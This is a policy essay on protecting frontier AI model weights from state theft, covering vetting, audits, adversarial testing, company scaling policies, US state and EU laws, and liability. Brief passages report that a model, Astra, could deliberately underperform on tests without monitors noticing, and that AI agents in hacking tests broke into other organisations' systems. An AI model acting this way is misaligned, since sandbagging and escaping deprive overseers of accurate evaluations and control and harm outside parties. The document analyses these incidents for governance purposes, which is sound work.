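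Much of the burden on research comes from the accompanying software rules. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in a weight enclave, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively. Someone who now tries ten small changes in a day might manage two or three if each approval took three hours. These rules would mainly affect people who work directly on the weights, such as those who fine-tune a model or study its internal workings. Other experiments can run elsewhere on the SL5 network, where the rules make quick prototyping easier.

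Staff vetting delays hiring and then takes up time every day. In the SL5 draft, every employee fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the top two levels also require interviews with the employee and references. Screening is repeated every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a secure area unescorted, and two must be present at all times, so one visiting technician can occupy two employees. Some staff also have to report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and accept restrictions after they leave. Good researchers may prefer to work for an employer without these requirements.

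Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. The drafters also doubt that private vetting is enough against a state, and think companies may need government involvement, which a national programme like the one IFP proposes could provide.

In the running example, the developer loses $0.5 billion a year to rivals that don't upgrade, partly because its research is slower. If the true loss were $1 billion, the incentive gap for a developer acting alone would rise from $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion. If all rivals had to upgrade, the gap would stay at $0.4 billion, because none of them would gain an advantage. Uncertainty about research speed is therefore a bigger problem for a rule that covers one company than for one that covers the industry, as long as foreign competitors don't take the business.

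### Four ways of checking

An official can check compliance by auditing documents, inspecting sites, testing the defences with simulated attacks, and requiring reports of incidents.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document audit | The controls exist and staff operate them | Whether they would stop an attack the drafters didn't foresee | Audit firms with AI security specialists |
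| On-site inspection | Buildings, cables and machines match the documents | Tampering inside a chip, or an employee working for a state | Mainly people with experience of government secure facilities |
| Adversarial testing | Particular routes to the weights that work | That no other route exists | Specialist firms and government teams; imitating a state closely may require clearances |
| Incident reporting | Attacks that the developer noticed | Attacks that nobody noticed | The developer reports; cleared analysts compare the reports with intelligence |

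A document audit depends on accurate records. Bill Wright of Everpure, a data storage company, told MeriTalk that auditors need the underlying data, and warned that an attacker could alter the logs and destroy the audit trail. His company has a commercial interest in the issue, but he is right that a state able to reach the weights might also be able to edit the logs. Auditors should therefore use copies of the logs that the developer's administrators can't change.

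On-site inspection needs an inspector from outside the company. The SL5 draft lets a developer's chief security officer or site security manager certify the developer's own facilities, but lists this as an open question. Self-certification is a weak basis for a fine or a contract. Inspectors can also miss tampered hardware. If a state had tampered with one chip in every thousand, a random sample of 500 would contain none of the altered chips about 61% of the time (0.999^500), and an inspector might not recognise an altered chip even if the sample included one.

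Adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, is the closest an official can get to measuring whether a real attack would succeed, but a failed test attack is weak evidence of security. If a state's routine operation had a 20% chance of success, five independent tests of the same quality would all fail about a third of the time (0.8^5). To be 95% confident that the chance of success is below 5%, testers would have to fail 59 times in a row. Each operation could cost up to $10 million, for a total of up to $590 million.

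Testers can learn more on a smaller budget if they start with some access to the system. The developer gives them an employee's account or control of one server, and they test whether the remaining barriers hold. This imitates an attacker who has recruited an insider or knows an undisclosed software flaw, without requiring a real insider or flaw. It doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to gain that initial access.

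The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness, and audit protocols seventh for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits and helped design the study. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The ranking is believable, but it doesn't show how much testing a government should buy.

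Incident reports are easy to misread, because a developer that reports no incidents may have excellent defences or poor detection. Reports are more useful if they include failed attempts and near misses, such as a blocked transfer from a weight enclave. Intelligence agencies can add what the developer can't see, including signs that a foreign service already has the model.

Checking compliance in several ways greatly reduces the penalty an official needs. Suppose a document audit has a 30% chance of exposing the invented developer if it skips the upgrade. If its rivals don't upgrade, the levers would have to be worth $3 billion a year to make it upgrade. Adding an adversarial test with an independent 40% chance of exposing it would raise the combined chance to 58% (1 − 0.7 × 0.6) and lower the required value to about $1.6 billion. A $10 million test would be well worth its cost, although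 it would add less if it overlooked the same weaknesses as the audit.

Anyone who thoroughly tests a developer's security also becomes a target for foreign intelligence services, because an auditor who knows the defences and can enter the building is effectively an insider. Auditors need vetting as strict as the staff's, and they should see evidence about the weights without having access to them.

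### The auditor in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary. Each company promises to have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

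Under the Accord, the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). These controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, for example whether they could help with chemical weapons or might hack other systems. The commitments don't mention theft of weights, so a company could pass a thorough audit while a foreign intelligence service copied its best model.

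The Accord also has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the signatories will develop the standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to evaluate, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could agree to a narrow scope or assess controls that it helped design. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the Accord's page.

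The auditors may also start a month before they have agreed standards to audit against. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The Accord currently does almost nothing for weight security, but it gets six companies to hire outside assessors who report to their boards, which could be useful. The simplest improvement would be to add weight security to each auditor's contract, with RAND's SL3 controls as the criteria. Government could then supply the tests for SL4, which ordinary auditors probably can't perform. It might also help if an official body wrote the standard. Crowell & Moring note that joint standard-setting by the companies may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs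 have already sued over alleged coordination to slow development.

States may settle some of the questions about auditors sooner. New California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits.

### How paper compliance arises

Paper compliance means satisfying the text of a standard without becoming much more secure, and it doesn't require dishonesty. A security manager has a deadline for the certificate and a research team that wants to keep working, and the standard usually allows several ways to meet the deadline without interrupting that work.

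The easiest way for a company to meet a standard without protecting its weights is to draw the boundary narrowly. It certifies the servers that store the finished model and leaves out the research cluster, where copies of the same weights sit during experiments. It can also grant exceptions, as when a researcher gets temporary access during vetting, the project runs late, and the access becomes permanent. Some NIST controls also let the company fill in details such as how often to test its defences, so it can promise a test "periodically" and hold one every three years.

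An auditor has a reason to accept the narrow boundary if the company chooses and pays the auditor and can choose another next year. Officials can reduce this pressure by assigning auditors, rotating them, or paying them from a fee on all developers. A false certificate may also lead to a fraud claim if it goes to a government customer, as under the Pentagon's CMMC scheme.

RAND has studied how nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators enforce security standards, as possible models for AI. Chemical leaks and stolen patient records are often discovered, but the copying of model weights may go unnoticed. Years without a known theft are therefore weak evidence that developers certified to a standard are secure.

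An official has to look for signs in the company's daily records instead. The number of people who can reach the weights should fall after the company adopts the standard. If it stays the same, someone has probably relabelled existing access as authorised. Two-person approval should sometimes end in a refusal, and thousands of requests approved within seconds suggest that the second person isn't reading them. Exceptions should have end dates that the company sticks to. Adversarial tests should find problems, at least in the early years, and the same problem shouldn't reappear in the next one.

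Complaints from researchers are informative too, because serious controls on weights slow work down, as the SL5 drafters acknowledge. If a developer reports that it reached SL4 and nobody's work changed, an inspector should recheck which systems the certificate covers.

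## Company commitments that tie security to model capability

A written standard has no effect until someone decides which models it covers and developers have a reason to follow it. Several developers have set their own rules for which models need more protection. They test new models for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards, including better security for the weights, if a model's abilities reach a stated level. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to the post announcing the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind calls its policy the Frontier Safety Framework.

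A capability threshold is attractive because developers pay for strict security only when a model could do serious harm. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can also agree in advance on what a company should do if one does.

### From a test result to stronger security

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of AI ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training create a known biological threat. It is "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger.

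Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. It tests a version that almost never refuses requests and has the best tools available, because someone trying to misuse the model would seek the same advantages. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower checks such as laboratory studies.

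OpenAI's policy requires security controls while a model with High capability is being developed, and safeguards against misuse before it is released. A model with Critical capability needs both during development. Until OpenAI has specified which controls and safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, its policy is to "halt further development".

A model is worth stealing as soon as it has been trained, which may be months before its release. If a developer's commitment required stronger security only at release, a thief could take the weights while the developer was still testing the model.

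### What the current policies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the policy's wording about states is in the recommendations for the industry.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; AI systems placed where they could commit serious sabotage; automated AI research | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement |
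| Security the company promises | At least its present "ASL-3" protections, plus research projects on much stronger security | At High, a list of practices such as strict access limits and outside audits; at Critical, controls it has yet to specify |
| Security it recommends to the industry | For new weapons and automated research, "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" | None |
| Wording on state attackers | For automated research, theft shouldn't help anyone, "including those backed by top-tier states" (a recommendation) | No mention of states in the security controls, which cover "external and internal adversaries" |
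| Attackers excluded | From ASL-3, since May 2025: sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state | None named |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and an oversight trust if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' risks | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |

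Neither company promises to stop a state from stealing its weights. Anthropic comes closer by describing the security it thinks would be needed, but says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

Even Anthropic's recommendation, which gives SL4 as the likely level, looks low for the most capable models. A model that could replace a company's entire research staff would probably be a top-priority target for a state, which calls for SL5. The recommendation could rise, because Anthropic would adjust the requirement to the strongest plausible attacker.

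Under Anthropic's policy, skill at hacking doesn't by itself trigger stronger weight security, because none of the four thresholds concerns hacking. This is true even though Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview and a state would have an obvious use for a model with such hacking skills. OpenAI does have a hacking threshold, but its list of controls doesn't make clear whether the company could withstand an intelligence service or only a criminal gang. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* recommends that OpenAI state which attackers it plans to withstand and which it does not. Adding this statement would take OpenAI almost no effort and would give an auditor something to check.

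### Anthropic's line in 2025 and its new policy in 2026

ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model had passed the capability threshold for ASL-3, but it says it applies the safeguards as a precaution when it can't tell.

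Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned ASL-3 security measures in October 2024 and still keeps it on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would get only temporary access to weights, after using a hardware key, giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Anthropic would also use fake weights as bait for intruders and regularly sweep for listening devices, which might have caught a recorder like the one at OpenAI.

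ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but don't cover the same attackers. SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as organised crime. Anthropic planned to check whether ASL-3 made it "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". At first, the only insiders Anthropic excluded from ASL-3's scope were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it extended the exclusion to all insiders working for a state and to any other sophisticated insiders.

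Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's change log. The biological threshold was based on the danger of large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone was more likely to cause this than theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, so protecting against them wouldn't change the risk much. This argument is reasonable for terrorism, but it doesn't address a foreign service that bribes one employee because it wants the model for its own hackers. An official who reads "ASL-3" in a company's report therefore shouldn't record it as SL3.

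Anthropic made the larger change on 24 February 2026. It had previously committed, in the words of the change log, "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The new policy promises a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research). If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If all competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

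Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the highest safeguards alone. It cites RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. It also argues that if careful developers paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The old promise was firmer, but it had little content at the levels that matter for state attackers, because Anthropic had left the safeguards above ASL-3 mostly undefined. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise the policy too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. GovAI also worries that other developers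 will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic replaced an unconditional promise with research projects on very strong security, which it had launched by April 2026, and public reports every three to six months. I think this is a real but modest loss for weight security. The reports must discuss whether Anthropic meets its own recommendations, so officials could use them to see how far it is from SL4.

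### What OpenAI did when Astra crossed the line

OpenAI's case is a better test because it involves the company's highest threshold, Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists new controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

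OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. In tests by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack on the computer running it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions stricter isolation and checkpoint encryption among the steps taken to secure development. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training, and a stolen encrypted copy is useless without the key.

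The threshold evidently changed security practice within days, but it is unclear how much safer it made the weights. OpenAI says its safeguards must cover two routes to severe harm: people misusing Astra and Astra taking unauthorised actions. It does not include theft, although a thief could misuse the model with none of the safeguards OpenAI spent those weeks improving. OpenAI has not said in any of its announcements which class of attacker the new weight protections should stop.

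The new security is also harder to attribute to the threshold because, shortly before, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the new security was a response to that incident and aimed to keep models from getting out. Some of it also hinders thieves, since weights are harder to copy from a machine with no route to the internet.

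The episode also shows how loosely a company can apply its own rule. OpenAI's policy was to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards and security standards. It paused some work, continued the rest under stricter controls, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. This may have complied with the policy if OpenAI had already settled on a standard internally, but outsiders can't tell because the announcements don't include a standard. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to revise the framework.

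OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many jobs were still on hold on 18 August. The only figure it gave was that monitoring its models used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

### Problems with testing for danger

Tests don't show definitively whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

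A test can also be too easy to show how capable a model is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so the company had to build a new test from 20 recent flaws.

Some tests underestimate a model's capabilities. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability. OpenAI also found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on a test without the monitors detecting it. The setup was artificial, but the finding makes a low score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

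It therefore makes sense to require stronger security when a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did on 7 August, and not to wait for proof. The invented developer shows roughly how cautious the rule should be. If its model is dangerous, the $1.5 billion upgrade to SL4 is worth $6 billion a year to society, as before. Suppose the theft of a harmless model costs only the developer's own $10 billion, which makes the upgrade worth $0.6 billion. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the upgrade pays for society when:

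6p + 0.6(1 − p) ≥ 1.5

This holds when p is at least one in six. A rule that required protection only once danger was more likely than not would come too late for many models that should have been protected.

Lead times are a harder problem. OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026 and designated Astra as Critical about seven months later, on 1 September. Less than four weeks passed between its first warning about Astra and the release. A company can encrypt files in that time, but putting up a shielded building or replacing its chips takes years. If a secure facility takes three years to prepare, a developer would have had to start in 2023 to have it ready for Astra, when no test would have shown anything alarming.

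A developer can use capability tests to determine which models must move into a secure facility, but the results come too late to determine when to start building it. That decision has to be based on something the developer knows years in advance.

### Computation as a cheaper trigger

The amount of computation used in training is an obvious candidate. A developer can estimate it before training starts:

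training computation = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of time in use × training time

A training run on 50,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second and in productive use 40% of the time, would reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. An official could check that estimate against chip purchases and electricity use without access to the model. The suspended export rule for weights used a threshold of 10^26 operations for similar reasons.

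However, training computation is only a rough guide to danger. A very large model might be harmless, and developers keep learning to get more ability from the same computation. If efficiency tripled every year, matching a model trained today with 10^26 operations would take only about 3.3 × 10^25 operations next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss both later models. OpenAI also notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before, and it tests smaller models distilled from larger ones if their ability increases unexpectedly. As training runs get bigger, a fixed threshold also covers more and more developers, including some whose models are well behind the most dangerous ones.

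Anthropic's 2024 policy used computation only to decide when to test models. It required a full assessment when "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips, so tripling both computation and efficiency increases it ninefold. If computation grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow fourfold in about six months.

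An official could combine a computation threshold with a capability threshold. The computation threshold would identify the developers that have to test their models, maintain SL3 and plan secure buildings. The capability threshold would then determine which of their models need SL4. The computation threshold can cover more developers than necessary because testing costs little compared with SL4. Regulators would need to revise it regularly, and they should be able to add a developer whose models turn out to be dangerous despite modest training runs.

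### What would make a broken commitment expensive

Even a well-designed trigger only specifies when a developer should act. At SL3, the hypothetical developer has an incentive gap of $0.9 billion a year. If it promises to reach SL4 but loses nothing by breaking the promise, the lever has zero value and the gap remains $0.9 billion.

A company can also change its commitment rather than break it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Several changes were improvements, such as giving its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews. But the July version also redefined the automated-research threshold. A model that greatly speeds up research now doesn't cross the threshold if other factors slow down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic explains its reasoning openly, and the capability is hard to define, but the company still sets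 the threshold it has to obey.

Commitments can still matter when the security upgrade is fairly cheap. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards and that it implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost. A deadline can get a large organisation to do something it is already partly inclined to do. Anthropic's employees add some pressure, because at least 200 of them see the full risk reports and any of them can report a breach anonymously. A developer would need to fear a more definite loss before spending $1.5 billion on an upgrade.

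Customers could penalize a developer for skipping the upgrade by leaving. With a 40% margin and a 50% chance of detection, the developer would have to risk losing $4.5 billion in sales, more than a fifth of its revenue, for the upgrade to be worthwhile. A bank might care a great deal about the security of its own data but less about the security of the weights, and it gains little by being the only customer to insist on SL4. Large buyers could have more effect if they all put the same requirement in their contracts.

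**Insurers** are less promising than they look. At SL3, the developer's expected loss from theft is $1 billion a year (10% × $10 billion), and at SL4 it is $0.4 billion. Moving from SL3 to SL4 would therefore cut a fair premium by $0.6 billion a year, but the developer already counts that benefit when it considers its own losses. Insurance would turn a risk that managers may ignore into a bill they have to pay, and the insurer might inspect the defences. But it would close the gap only if the policy also covered about $15 billion of harm to other people, and a developer has little reason to buy that cover unless a court could make it pay for that harm. An insurer may also refuse to cover state attacks, since one campaign could hit several developers at once.

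Investors have leverage because developers need so much capital. Anthropic says it raised $65 billion in a single round. If the hypothetical developer raised $20 billion in a year and weak security lowered its share price by 5%, its existing owners would lose about $1 billion. That would be just enough to close the gap if investors were 90% likely to find out about the weak security. But investors share the company's losses and not most of society's, so they would have little reason to pay less for the shares unless they expected customers, courts or regulators to punish the company.

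Developers could also agree to upgrade together. If all rivals upgraded, the gap would fall to $0.4 billion. Each company could pay a deposit that it would lose if an auditor found it below SL4. At a 50% chance of detection, the deposit at risk each year would have to be $0.8 billion, or $1.8 billion if a company that cheated could also take $0.5 billion of business from its slower rivals. The companies would also need legal advice because joint standards raise antitrust concerns.

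The existing policies contain a weak version of such an agreement, which a single competitor with poor safeguards can undo. Anthropic promises to match its rivals only if all leading competitors have strong safety measures. OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than that developer, but it could do all three and still have less security than it has now.

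## Security duties in law, fines and liability

Unlike a company's own commitments, a law can bind every competitor at once. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models that address the security of weights. The American laws mainly require developers to describe their security measures and follow them. Only the EU law directly requires developers to protect weights, and the protection need only be "adequate".

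| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Duty on weights | Publish a framework that covers weight security, and follow it | Presumably the same | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | Ensure adequate cybersecurity |
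| Names state attackers | No | Probably not | No | No |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### What the three states require

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that all three state laws use the same core template. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, much like those Anthropic and OpenAI had already written. California's version must cover ten topics, including how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to Mayer Brown's summary (2025).

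The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to write, implement and comply with a published framework. The state can fine a company that doesn't follow its framework, but the company chooses what goes into it. A company that promises to keep weights on servers with restricted access, and does so, complies even if any competent intelligence service could get in, whereas one that promises security level 4 (SL4) but reaches only SL3 has broken the law. A careful lawyer would advise against promising SL4, so the Act may make published frameworks vaguer.

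A foreign intelligence service is an external party, and an employee it bribes is an internal one, so the Act nominally covers state attackers. However, it doesn't specify how strong an attack the defences must withstand. Its definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of what a state would do with stolen weights. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight". If an intelligence officer directed a stolen model to attack a power company, the attack would fall outside the definition, although the model's help with a biological weapon could fall within it.

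The Act also doesn't define "unreleased", so it is unclear which weights the duty covers. The word most naturally means weights that outsiders can't download, including those of a model the developer sells access to online. But the Act also requires developers to give a model's "release date" in a report due when they deploy it, so "release" could mean deployment, in which case the duty would end at launch. A regulator should settle this in guidance.

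The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. In 2027, large developers have to file a statement of their names, offices, owners and contacts, which does not protect model weights. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* gives 1 January 2027 as the date for the safeguards.

The audit is Illinois's main addition, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent in California or New York. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules are better than the White House Accord's. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can still pass.

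The incident-reporting rule has a larger gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the theft of weights qualifies only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer would therefore not have to tell Illinois if a foreign intelligence service copied its best model. Removing that condition would add little burden and would tell officials about thefts of weights, which is the information they most lack.

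The penalties are small. New York's law originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but a 2026 amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A $3 million fine is 0.2% of the yearly cost of moving to SL4 for the hypothetical developer.

New York's law may still matter most for protecting weights, because it gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that this regulator has led on cybersecurity for almost a decade. The regulator could require frameworks to include RAND's SL3 controls without a new statute, if its power extends that far.

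California nearly imposed a direct security duty. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, would have required a written safety and security protocol before training began, and reasonable protection against "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for well-resourced hackers who often work for a state. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and the template that followed has no equivalent requirement.

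### The EU's duty to protect

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). A developer with poor security could satisfy the American template by describing its security honestly and keeping to that description, but still breach the EU duty.

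A voluntary code of practice partly explains what "adequate" means. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The code's security chapter covers physical security, insider threats and access to systems. Its measures include multi-factor authentication, according to ASIS International.

Under the version of the code published in July 2025, each signatory sets its own security goal. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. A leading developer could hardly claim to expect no interest from foreign intelligence services. But the code doesn't specify how capable an intelligence service the company must withstand, so one signatory could reasonably aim for SL3 and another for SL5. The code also asks signatories to report a serious breach,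 such as the copying of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The Act may not cover some of the models that a state would most want to steal. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If a developer keeps a dangerous model for internal use, the Act may not require it to protect the weights. The code applies throughout a model's life, but it can't widen what the Act covers.

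### Enforcement so far

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one on safety and security sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, and one on copyright and training data sent to more than 30 companies. In the security requests, the Office reportedly asked how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and how they protect the buildings and machines it runs on. Companies can be fined for misleading answers, so their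 replies should be more reliable than their public statements. The Commission has not named the recipients.

The first formal proceedings will probably concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, rather than weight security. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over such break-ins, perhaps that month. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt whether the Act covers incidents during testing, while a Commission official thinks it can when a model escapes and affects the EU market. The answer will help determine whether developers must protect the weights of models they haven't yet released, because that duty depends on the same exemption.

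The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff members work on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Probably few of them have inspected a site built to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

There appear to be no publicly known fines for poor weight security under any of the four laws. New York's duties and Illinois's framework and audit duties have not yet taken effect.

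### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Trump administration prefers a national law to separate state ones, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* describes the administration's National Policy Framework for AI as part of a pre-emption effort. But a policy framework can't override a state statute; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and so far the state laws stand.

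Illinois officials can designate federal rules as a substitute for the Illinois Act if those rules are substantially equivalent to it and include independent audits. A developer can then comply with the federal rules alone, but violating them also violates the Act.

Federal pre-emption would do little to weaken the protection of weights at the moment, because the state laws require so little. The danger is that Congress overrides them without replacing them, which would also end the chance of stricter rules from New York. A federal security duty would be much better than three state ones, because it could bind every developer operating in the country and federal inspectors could use classified intelligence about who is attacking.

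### Liability for harm done with stolen weights

If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it to shut down a hospital's computers, injured patients could sue the developer for negligence, arguing that it had failed to take reasonable care of something dangerous. They usually couldn't sue the foreign state, because it has immunity. The hospital could claim for damaged property, but American courts generally reject negligence claims from people who have no relationship with the defendant and have only lost money. Investors might sue if the developer had misled them about its security.

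The Illinois Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights alone. They would have to rely on ordinary law and prove both that a theft happened and that the attacker used the stolen model. Proving the model was used may be impossible if a freely available one could have done the same job. The developer will argue that a hostile state caused the harm, not the developer's carelessness. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but it is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and developers themselves publish documents about the risk of theft.

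Finally, victims must show that better security would probably have prevented the theft. In the running example, SL4 lowers the yearly risk from 10% to 4%, so it would prevent 60% of thefts. This is just enough to meet a "more likely than not" standard. If SL4 lowered the risk only to 6%, it would prevent 40% of thefts, and on these statistics alone every victim would lose, including those whom better security would have protected.

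A court would decide whether SL3 counts as reasonable care. A well-known American test, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. The upgrade to SL4 costs $1.5 billion a year and spares other people $5.4 billion in expected harm (0.06 × $90 billion), so a developer that skipped it would fail the test. The developer might be liable even if all its competitors were also at SL3. In 1932, an appeals court held a tug owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few owners supplied them.

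Following an official standard is usually evidence of reasonable care without being a complete defence. The Illinois Act offers no shield either, since it leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. A legislature could make the standard a full defence, and the numbers show why it might want to. Suppose the chance of discovering a theft is 50%, the chance of tracing the harm to the stolen model is 25%, and the chance of winning in court is 40%. The developer can then expect to pay for 5% of the harm to others:

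| | Expected yearly payments at SL3 | At SL4 | Value of upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL4 is no defence | $0.45 billion | $0.18 billion | $0.27 billion |
| SL4 is a full defence | $0.45 billion | Nothing | $0.45 billion |

The full defence makes upgrading more attractive because it removes liability for thefts that SL4 fails to stop. But the victims of those thefts get nothing, and the developer has no legal reason to go beyond SL4. A defence based on a weak standard, such as SL3, would be worse than none because the developer would stay at that level.

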